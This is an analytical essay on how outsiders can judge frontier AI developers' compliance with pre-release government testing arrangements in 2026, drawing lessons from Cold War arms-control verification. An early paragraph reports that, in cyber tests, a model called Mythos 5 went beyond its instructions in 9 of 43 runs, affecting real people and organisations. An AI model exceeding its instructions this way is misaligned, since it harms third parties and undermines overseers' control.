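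Other evidence suggested that Anthropic was responsible. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. That test would be hard to explain if the US government was keeping new American models from the UK.

A third possible explanation is a falling-out between Anthropic and the institute. On 4 August UK AISI had published a report on tests in which Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so Anthropic might have wanted better precautions before sending a successor. The timing is the only evidence for this, and neither side has linked the two events.

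The table uses invented numbers to show how an outsider might have weighed the three explanations. The assumed probability that Anthropic would mention coordinating with the US government is 0.5 if the government had asked it to hold the model back, and 0.1 otherwise. The assumed probability that the institute would get to test Astra is 0.3 if there was such a request, and 0.9 otherwise.

| Explanation | Starting probability | After Anthropic's announcement | After the news about Astra |
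|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own choice | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| A request from the US government | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| A reaction to the August incident | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

On these numbers, a careful reader in early September would have been unsure whether Anthropic had declined, and could not have stated it as fact. British officials seem to have come closest to the right answer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, they feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration. Anthropic had not explained its reasons.

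### The American request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

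The American official said the request was meant to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Officials from both governments had therefore confirmed the request, and the American official worked for the administration whose policy it was. That is much better evidence than anything outsiders had in early September. The companies declined to comment.

The request probably explains why Mythos 5.1 did not go to Britain, but the dates leave some doubt. None of these accounts says whether the White House made its request before the launch on 1 September. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House gave the instruction in September and that it prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, which would put the instruction and the restriction within a day or so of each other. The official told Politico that reviewing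 models in America first had been "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests the policy began earlier. That claim seems inconsistent with UK AISI's test of Astra, unless American testers had already finished with the model before UK AISI received it.

Some coverage remained out of date. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported the White House request, but its subheading still said Anthropic had "declined" to submit a model for the second time in a month. By then the question of early access also concerned Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all launched on 22 September.

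Washington's request wasn't an order, so Anthropic could in theory have refused it. But refusing would have been risky, because the same government had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June. Critics can still blame Anthropic for agreeing, or for not telling the public why Britain had been left out. If the company had promised the institute early access to every model, complying with Washington would have broken that promise. But the episode is very weak evidence about whether Anthropic avoids testing when it is free to choose, because a company keen to be tested and one keen to escape testing could both have withheld Mythos 5.1 after such a request.

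The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had already reversed the restriction. According to Butcher, the newspaper said Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

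The institute later tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, which required OpenAI's cooperation. These tests are better evidence of access than a reported change of policy, which doesn't show that the institute started receiving models. But without a date for the institute's access, outsiders still can't tell whether it came early.

### How accurate were the outsiders?

| What outsiders concluded | How it turned out | What settled it | Time from release |
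|---|---|---|---|
| Most companies gave no early access in early 2024 | Probably right | Nothing conclusive | Still open |
| Those companies broke the Bletchley promise | Unknown | Nothing; the full terms are unpublished | Still open |
| UK AISI did not have Gemini 2.5 Pro before release | Right | Google's statement to TIME | 157 days |
| Google broke the Seoul commitments | Depends on the meaning of deployment and the detail required | Nothing | Still open |
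| UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 before launch | Right | The institute's director acknowledged it | 24 days at most |
| Anthropic chose to keep Mythos 5.1 from Britain | Probably wrong, or at least incomplete | Officials speaking to Politico and Bloomberg | 23 to 24 days |

Outsiders were good at working out whether the institute had access to a model. They were much worse at explaining why it didn't, and they couldn't establish a breach in any of the three cases. A missing model card and an evasive press office are fairly good clues that testing didn't happen before launch. But they barely help distinguish a reluctant company from an obedient one, and they can't show what the missing text of an agreement says.

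The conclusions about access are a small sample, biased toward disputes where there was something to report. If an outsider suspected in 2025 that a company had withheld a model, asked, and got a convincing answer the same day, nobody would have written about it. The real rate of false suspicions could therefore be much higher than the table suggests.

Every case that was settled required someone with inside knowledge to speak, and how quickly that happened depended on whether they had a reason to talk. Google had little to gain from volunteering when it had sent Gemini 2.5 Pro to the institute, and made its admission only when a reporter asked about the model, which had been public for months. The White House request became public because officials were willing to discuss it. British officials, who wanted their access back, confirmed the request within a day of Politico's report.

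## What can be deduced about the secret US framework for reviewing models?

The request to hold models back from Britain was part of a wider American effort to examine powerful models before other users get them. The rules for that effort are in the unpublished White House framework. Outsiders can reconstruct a fair amount of it if they track the source of each piece, since an inference is only as reliable as the evidence it combines. Official text is the best evidence, followed by government statements. Press reports and lawsuit allegations are weaker, because most of the reporters' sources are anonymous and a plaintiff wants to win.

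### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

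The other task was to design the voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose trusted partners, the organisations that may use a covered model before its general release. The order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, so some partners may be ordinary organisations.

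The order also denies that this section authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

All these instructions are for agencies, so a company that never contacts the government does not violate the order. Any promise a company made must therefore be in the framework or in a separate agreement. The order's threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers might not be covered.

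### When the 30 days end

The executive order provides for developers to give the government access to models "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) correctly counts the period of up to 30 days back from that release, whereas Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) counts it back from public release.

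Whether the government's early access is counted up to the partner release or the public release can decide whether a company kept its promise. Suppose the government gets a model on 1 March, trusted partners get it on 21 March and the public gets it on 10 April. The government had the model 20 days before the partners and 40 days before the public. If the company had promised a full 30 days, it broke its promise if the count stops at the partner release, but kept it if the count stops at the public release. An outsider who knows only the public release date will tend to overestimate the time the government had.

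Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the group's lawsuit over the framework, describes the government's access as "exclusive", a word the order doesn't use. Under the order, the government gets access before other trusted partners, but nothing in it stops a developer from giving the model to a private safety tester at the same time.

The order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so one day of access would be consistent with it. The framework may have turned this into a fixed period, or may count the days differently. The order shows what the president asked for, but we can't tell from it what the companies later agreed to.

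### The events of June and July

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department's export-control agency issued a directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protect Democracy alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the company could not check the nationality of so many users.

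The government's concerns included a disputed security flaw that adversaries might exploit, according to RUSI. The complaint alleges that officials first allowed a limited set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

The framework did not exist yet at the time of the suspension, so the suspension is not evidence that Anthropic broke it. The framework's final text is dated 31 July, seven weeks after the directive. Even the executive order was only ten days old, so Anthropic could not have given the government 30 days with Fable 5 between the signing and the launch.

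OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying that the government had requested the limited preview and that OpenAI had told officials who was taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

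The request is well established, because OpenAI described it in public and had little reason to invent it. Protect Democracy also alleges, "on information and belief", that OpenAI "negotiated a private agreement" with the government. Plaintiffs use that legal phrase for something they believe but don't know first-hand. OpenAI's statement is equally consistent with a written agreement and with a phone call.

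The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The administration can reply that the order rules out mandatory licensing and that the June directive relied on a separate power. Both points can be true. Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". If refusing is risky, a large American developer has probably cooperated, at least in ways that officials can see, but that cooperation is poor evidence that it would keep a promise nobody was enforcing.

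On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. It may have met the order's deadline of 2 July, since it had "already begun" taking in flaws, according to the press release quoted in the complaint. By September it relied on VINCE, a platform for reporting such flaws, rather than the broader system described in July, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The White House had not named the participating companies or published their terms when Protect Democracy sued. Any promise to share flaws through GOLD EAGLE is separate from a promise to submit models for review, so a company could keep one and break the other.

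### What reporters learned about the text

On 4 August officials went over the finished framework with selected companies. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, and *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) adds Google. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. All four therefore probably take part, though the government has not confirmed this.

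Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gave the first account of the framework's contents, citing several people briefed on the meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) relays further details from the press. Protect Democracy has not seen the framework either, so these details are no more reliable for appearing in a court filing.

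| Reported feature of the framework | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Official text of the order; the framework may differ |
| Completed by the deadline of 1 August | Government statement |
| Covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk | Press report |
| Exempts open models | Press reports from several outlets |
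| Restricts company employees' access to the model during a 30-day review | Press report relayed in a lawsuit |
| Keeps the model in a high-security environment that logs all access | Press report relayed in a lawsuit |
| Gives the review to officials from several parts of the government | Press report relayed in a lawsuit |
| Includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | Inference from press reports |

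The exemption for open models is one of the best-supported press claims. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported it, and Mitchell wrote that officials were considering extending the framework to such models. The release of an open model in August without a review is therefore not a reason to suspect a company of evading review.

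The definition of a covered model is less helpful because, according to Axios' sources, the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Under the order, the NSA can decide whether a model is covered if its developer asks. But a developer that doesn't ask can plausibly say it thought its model wasn't covered, much as OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Companies outside the process know even less. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that firms without a briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. So if a small developer doesn't submit a model, the reason may only be that nobody told it how. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, *The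 Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and how it affects sharing with foreign governments.

### The index of withheld records

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and sued on 1 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the Executive Office of the President, answered for all four on 30 October. It withheld all 30 records it listed, a total of 60 pages, but supplied an index with a short description of each (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

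| Withheld records | Pages | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying cleared trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information, and Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as legal advice and communications with the president.

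The index is better evidence than an anonymous briefing because it is a government statement that the agencies may have to defend before a judge. It dates the framework one day before the deadline, which supports the claim that the administration finished on time, which some observers had doubted.

Officials were clearing trusted partners at least 36 days before the framework was finished. The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. That fits OpenAI's account well, though the message could also concern Mythos 5, which was returning to selected users at about the same time. In either case, the seven-page framework may record arrangements that the government had already made with individual companies.

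The messages concern access to a "covered model", but the threshold for covered models wasn't due until 1 August. The NSA may have set it early, or officials may have used the label loosely or added it when they wrote the index in October. If the label was used before the threshold was set, a company in June could not have worked out for itself whether its model was covered.

According to ONCD, officials chose the partners from confidential customer lists that had been "submitted" to it for national security purposes. The companies presumably supplied the lists, since they know who their customers are. ONCD's statement is the most direct public evidence that companies carried out part of the arrangement, but it doesn't show which companies did so, whether the lists were complete, or how many customers the government turned down.

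The number of messages is harder to interpret. Public accounts mention four limited releases in the period: the return of Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. That would be an average of seven messages per release. Officials may have cleared partners in batches, or companies may have had more models under review than the public knew about.

The last message in the index is from 17 September, two days after Protect Democracy and the government agreed on a narrower request. Clearances probably didn't stop that week. More likely, the agencies searched only for records that existed at about that date.

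The index also lists no record of a company signing up to the framework, but the narrower request didn't cover such records. It covered the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. An agreement signed by OpenAI, for example, is therefore about as likely to be missing from the index if it exists as if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.

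The request did ask for GOLD EAGLE's terms, and the index lists none. This is modest evidence that companies had received no written terms, especially since the four agencies Protect Democracy sued included the Treasury, which the order put in charge of the clearinghouse. But Protect Democracy had not sued the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which also had roles in GOLD EAGLE.

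The only record ONCD cites on legal authority is the draft order that preceded the one the president signed. This suggests that the agencies had no later memorandum explaining the framework's legal basis, or at least didn't find one. A voluntary programme may not need much legal authority. If so, the government probably can't take a company to court simply for breaking the framework, though it could punish the company in other ways.

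### Was the framework classified?

In August, an official began a remark with "Just because things are unclassified" and said the White House wouldn't broadcast the framework to everyone. Protect Democracy argued in September that the text appeared to be unclassified, because of this remark and because officials had shown it to private companies. In October, ONCD claimed Exemption 1 for it, writing that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That wording is close to the official test for Top Secret information, "exceptionally grave damage".

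The simplest explanation is that the official was speaking loosely. The remark was about "things", and a press briefer may not know how a document is marked. The remark may also have been true in August if officials classified the framework later. American rules allow them to classify a document even after someone has requested it, as long as a senior official takes part in the decision. The framework is dated 31 July, but that doesn't show when it was classified.

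Perhaps only some passages are sensitive, such as references to the NSA's threshold. The government would then normally have to release the rest, but ONCD says no part can reasonably be separated. That is hard to believe of seven pages about a voluntary programme, since newspapers had been reporting some of its rules since August. It could be true, though, if nearly every paragraph mentions how the government tests models.

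Participants complained that they were "relying on memory" of the framework, which suggests that officials showed companies the text without letting them keep it. People handle classified documents this way, which is a small point in the government's favour, but they do the same with documents they merely don't want leaked.

The claim of Exemption 5 is also questionable, because the privilege for internal deliberations normally protects advice given before a decision, not the final rules. The privilege for presidential communications is broader, but officials weaken any claim of privilege when they share a document with outside companies.

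The administration refused to produce the documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Whether the refusal broke that agreement depends on its terms. Protect Democracy's own proposed schedule let the agencies either hand over records or justify withholding them, and the index was an attempt to justify withholding them. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and there appears to have been none by early December.

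Whether the framework is classified or merely unpublished also matters for judging companies. If it is classified, a company that follows every rule can't describe those rules in a system card, so its silence is not evidence of a breach. If it is merely unpublished, a company might be free to say that it gave the government 30 days. The order's "nondisclosure requirements" are meant to protect the developer's model while the government has it, and nothing in the order forbids a developer to talk about its own conduct.

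### What CAISI no longer publishes

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the decision on covered models to the NSA and only requires officials to consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI's public reports have been on hold since June, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre's staff were reporting to the White House.

These changes don't necessarily make the testing worse. The NSA knows far more about hacking than a small civilian centre does, and testers in a classified setting can use methods they could never publish. But outsiders lose several kinds of evidence.

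The greatest loss is the government's own account of the testing. When CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published their report on OpenAI's o1, readers could compare it with OpenAI's system card. For a model released today, the company may be the only source for a claim that American testers had access before launch.

A missing report is also weaker evidence than it used to be that a company withheld a model from testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of withholding was 0.2 and that the centre used to publish a report on half the models it tested. A missing report would then be twice as likely for an untested model as for a tested one, and would raise the probability of withholding to 0.33. With publication on hold, the probability stays at 0.2.

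The change in reporting lines weakens the evidence that officials do release. An independent technical body might contradict a White House statement that a company had cooperated. If the body's staff report to the White House, their agreement adds little, because both statements may come from the same decision. An administration could overlook a missed deadline by a developer it is friendly with, or exaggerate one by a developer it is feuding with.

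British testers can partly fill the gap, but only with models that companies and the White House let them have.

### What the traces show about compliance

Outsiders can check some promises about distribution. OpenAI agreed to limit access to GPT-5.6 at first, and customers could see that it did. Anthropic likewise offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. If either company had given early access to a customer the government hadn't cleared, that customer might well have said so publicly. Proving a breach would still require the list of cleared partners, which is in the 28 withheld messages.

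It is much harder to check how long the government had a model, but the framework's date allows one rough test. A 30-day review that began on 31 July would have ended on 30 August, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for partners on 1 September, so a full review under the finished framework was possible. The dates are consistent with Anthropic waiting for the review to end, but a company that gave no access could have launched on the same day.

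GPT-6.2 Astra is a better test, because more of its dates are public. SecureBio, the private tester, got an early version on 26 October. If the framework gave the government a fixed and exclusive 30 days, officials would have needed the model by 26 September. That would have been an odd time to hand over the next model, because OpenAI had just decided to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and two days later it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

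The reported restriction on employees is also hard to reconcile with what happened. OpenAI sent SecureBio an updated version after 30 October and released the model on 17 November. Unless the repair already existed, somebody at OpenAI was working on the model in the 18 days before its release.

The dates are better evidence that the strictest account of the framework is wrong than that OpenAI broke the framework. The NSA may have decided that GPT-6.2 Astra wasn't covered, or the review may have been shorter than 30 days, as the order allows. Private testers may not count as partners. The restriction may stop most employees from using the model but exempt those who repair it, or it may apply only to the copy that the government is examining. Each of these explanations is more plausible than a breach, because OpenAI was under investigation, had just shelved a model and badly needed the government's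 goodwill.

It would be a stronger warning sign if a developer released a closed model with clearly record-breaking hacking abilities to the public without a partner stage. Even then, the developer could say that the NSA had found the model to be below the threshold. The threshold is classified and the NSA doesn't announce its decisions, so an outsider could check this only by asking the agency, and could expect no answer.

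## What does arms control teach about judging compliance from a distance?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had to judge each other's promises about weapons that neither wanted the other to inspect. In early 1963 they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and disagreed partly over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

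### Limits that a satellite could count

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that needed no inspectors. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles. Each side would check the other's compliance by national technical means, its own remote monitoring from outside the other's territory. This mostly meant satellites, though the US government did not publicly confirm until 1978 that it used photographic satellites to monitor compliance.

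The negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which took months to dig and couldn't move, but they couldn't count spare missiles in a warehouse, so the Interim Agreement limited launchers instead of missiles. The ABM Treaty eventually allowed each country 100 launchers at a single site, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. A 101st launcher would have been a breach regardless of its stated purpose. Garwin and Sagdeev point out in *Verification of Compliance with the ABM Treaty* that the treaty banned everything it didn't specifically permit, which left less room for argument about unfamiliar equipment.

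The agreements also protected the monitoring. The Interim Agreement (reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021) bars each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or using "deliberate concealment measures" to impede them. Neither country could legally blind the other's satellites or put a roof over a silo to hide it. The ban on concealment exempted current construction and overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under cover could keep doing so.

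The two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear security, lists "ambiguous situations" among the matters the commission dealt with. The commission met in private, so a government could ask about something odd in a photograph before accusing the other in public.

### Measuring a bomb from another continent

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Photographs could not show whether a test had exceeded this limit. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

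An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismologists thousands of miles away can measure them. The magnitude m is a logarithmic measure of a wave's size, so one extra unit means a wave ten times as large. Using tests whose yields they already know, seismologists fit a straight line:

m = a + b log Y

Y is the yield in kilotons, the logarithm is to base 10, and a and b are constants. To estimate an unknown yield, they measure m and solve for Y:

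Y = 10^((m − a) / b)

American seismologists derived their constants from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains why those constants were wrong for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old and cold and transmits waves strongly, so a bomb of the same size produces a higher magnitude there than in Nevada.

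Suppose that b is 0.75 at both sites and that a Soviet explosion reads 0.35 units higher than an equal one in Nevada. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons then has this magnitude, where a is Nevada's constant:

m = a + 0.35 + 0.75 log 150

An analyst who reads the yield off Nevada's line gets:

log Y = (m − a) / 0.75 = log 150 + 0.35 / 0.75 = 2.176 + 0.467 = 2.643

That is a yield of about 440 kilotons, nearly three times the limit. Even a 52-kiloton test would appear to break the treaty.

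The Office of Technology Assessment supports part of this calculation. It gives a formula of the same form, puts the offset between the two sites at about 0.3 to 0.4, and reproduces estimates for the six largest Soviet tests that use 0.35. It can't confirm the 0.75, because the government's values for a and b were classified, but that figure matches a formula for Semipalatinsk published after the Cold War. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) quote that formula and one for Nevada in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, and the National Academies give another pair. The slopes differ slightly between the sites in both pairs, but using either pair changes the answer little.

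| Source of the constants | Semipalatinsk | Nevada | Legal 150-kiloton test read on Nevada's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified example | 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.10 + 0.75 log Y | 440 kilotons |
| Khalturin and colleagues | 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 470 kilotons |
| National Academies | 4.45 + 0.77 log Y | 3.87 + 0.86 log Y | 420 kilotons |

Seismologists could detect the problem from outside the Soviet Union because explosions also produce surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) compared the deep and surface waves from 33 Soviet explosions. Applying Nevada's line to the deep waves gave yields three to four times as high as those estimated from the surface waves.

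### How the United States came to accuse the Soviet Union

An American test had already shown that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb beneath an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the formula put the yield at 300 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the Air Force's monitoring service began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit in 1976, and President Carter's administration protested privately. In 1977 the service's scientific panel agreed that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction, but recommended only about half the value that the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

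Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2 magnitude units. If the true offset was 0.35, the estimate for a legal 150-kiloton test would still have been about 240 kilotons. The panel guarded so heavily against missing a breach that it made a false accusation much more likely.

During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although its own agencies were divided. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that three agencies, including the CIA, thought the Soviet Union had probably not broken the treaty, while three thought it had. President Reagan sided with the second group.

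The accusers had an argument that did not depend on Nevada's constants. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* pointed out that analysts can compare tests at the same site very accurately, and saw a pattern of violations in the tests at Semipalatinsk. It regarded the 1977 correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk did grow about two years after the treaty took effect. That would be suspicious if the earlier ones had been at the limit, but nobody knew whether they had been. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic.

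Officials also misused the uncertainty in the measurements. The government described its method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. A 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 or less, but Defense Department witnesses cited the factor of two to tell Congress that a test measured at 150 might really be 300, as if a country could count on such a low reading. A 200-kiloton test would read 150 or less about one time in five, but if the errors were random and independent, all five tests in a series of five would do so only about once in 2,600 series.

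That protection works only against random errors. The difference in rock distorted every Soviet reading in the same direction, so more tests and more seismometers would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

A better check was to apply the accusers' method to the United States, whose conduct they knew. With a low correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about the same number of American tests appeared to as well. Either both countries were cheating at a similar rate, or the method produced apparent violations when countries tested close to the limit.

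### The joint experiment of 1988

The simplest remedy was to measure a Soviet explosion at the test site and compare the result with the seismic reading. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify a treaty they thought the United States couldn't verify.

In August and September 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests. They lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the scientists estimated the yield from how fast the cable shortened.

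| Test | Measured with the cable | Estimated from seismic waves |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test, September | 115 kilotons (American team), 122 (Soviet team) | 113 kilotons |
| American test, August | 155 to 163 kilotons | 140 kilotons |

Both governments kept the official results secret, so these figures come from press reports and independent seismologists. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated the figure of 113 in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*. They used curves they had worked out earlier, so the agreement is a fair test of the curves, at least for one explosion.

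The American result embarrassed President Reagan's administration, which had promoted the cable method as more accurate. That method put an American test over the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate put the same test within it. The State Department insisted that the test complied. The treaty also allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, so a reading of 155 would not have proved a violation. An outsider who had read only the headline limit would not have known about this allowance.

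In 1990 President Bush's administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote instead that past evidence had suggested some tests were too large. Hafemeister thinks the original charge was political, meant to resist Soviet calls for a complete test ban, and van der Vink and Paine argue much the same. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that helped run seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so readers may want to be a little careful with the account of motives, which has much less support than the seismology.

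Soviet scientists later published the yields of some tests from before the treaty, and these agreed closely with independent estimates. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, found that every test at the main site from 1976 to mid-1988 was consistent with compliance. The largest had an estimated yield of 170 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit but within the margin of error. Sykes could not rule out that some tests exceeded the limit by 10% or less. The United States was therefore probably wrong to allege large violations, but nobody has shown that every Soviet test was legal.

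### Krasnoyarsk, Sverdlovsk and yellow rain

Other accusations had different outcomes. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar station under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one in the interior could help direct a nationwide missile defence. This one was almost 3,000 miles from the north-eastern border it faced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

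The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reports that American officials first called it "almost certainly" a violation and then, in a February 1985 report to Congress, a definite one. They were right, and the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded in a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The Soviet government admitted this publicly only in 1989, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the station an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

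Krasnoyarsk was close to an ideal case for judging compliance from a distance. The rule was public and covered the radar's location and direction, which a satellite could see, and the building was far too big to hide. Yet the radar had been under construction for several years before the satellite found it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Official channels didn't help much either. At a formal treaty review in August 1988, the United States complained that Moscow would correct its violations only in return for unacceptable concessions, according to a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1988).

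The Americans were less reliable in judging why the radar was there. Some analysts saw it as preparation for a nationwide missile defence, but Hafemeister judges that it had no military significance for shooting down American missiles. So a clear breach can be much less dangerous than the people who discover it fear.

The Sverdlovsk case took longer to settle because the evidence was inside a closed city. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people there. The following March, the US government publicly asked whether the cause was an accident at a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The question mattered because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned making or stockpiling germs as weapons. The convention had no inspectors to investigate.

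Anthrax does spread through meat, so the outbreak alone wasn't enough to tell whether bad meat or a laboratory leak had caused it. Outsiders could have told from where the victims were, since people who breathed in germs from a laboratory should have been downwind of it, whereas bad meat would sicken people wherever they ate it. But outsiders couldn't get that information. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who examined the Soviet account in the 1980s, found it plausible.

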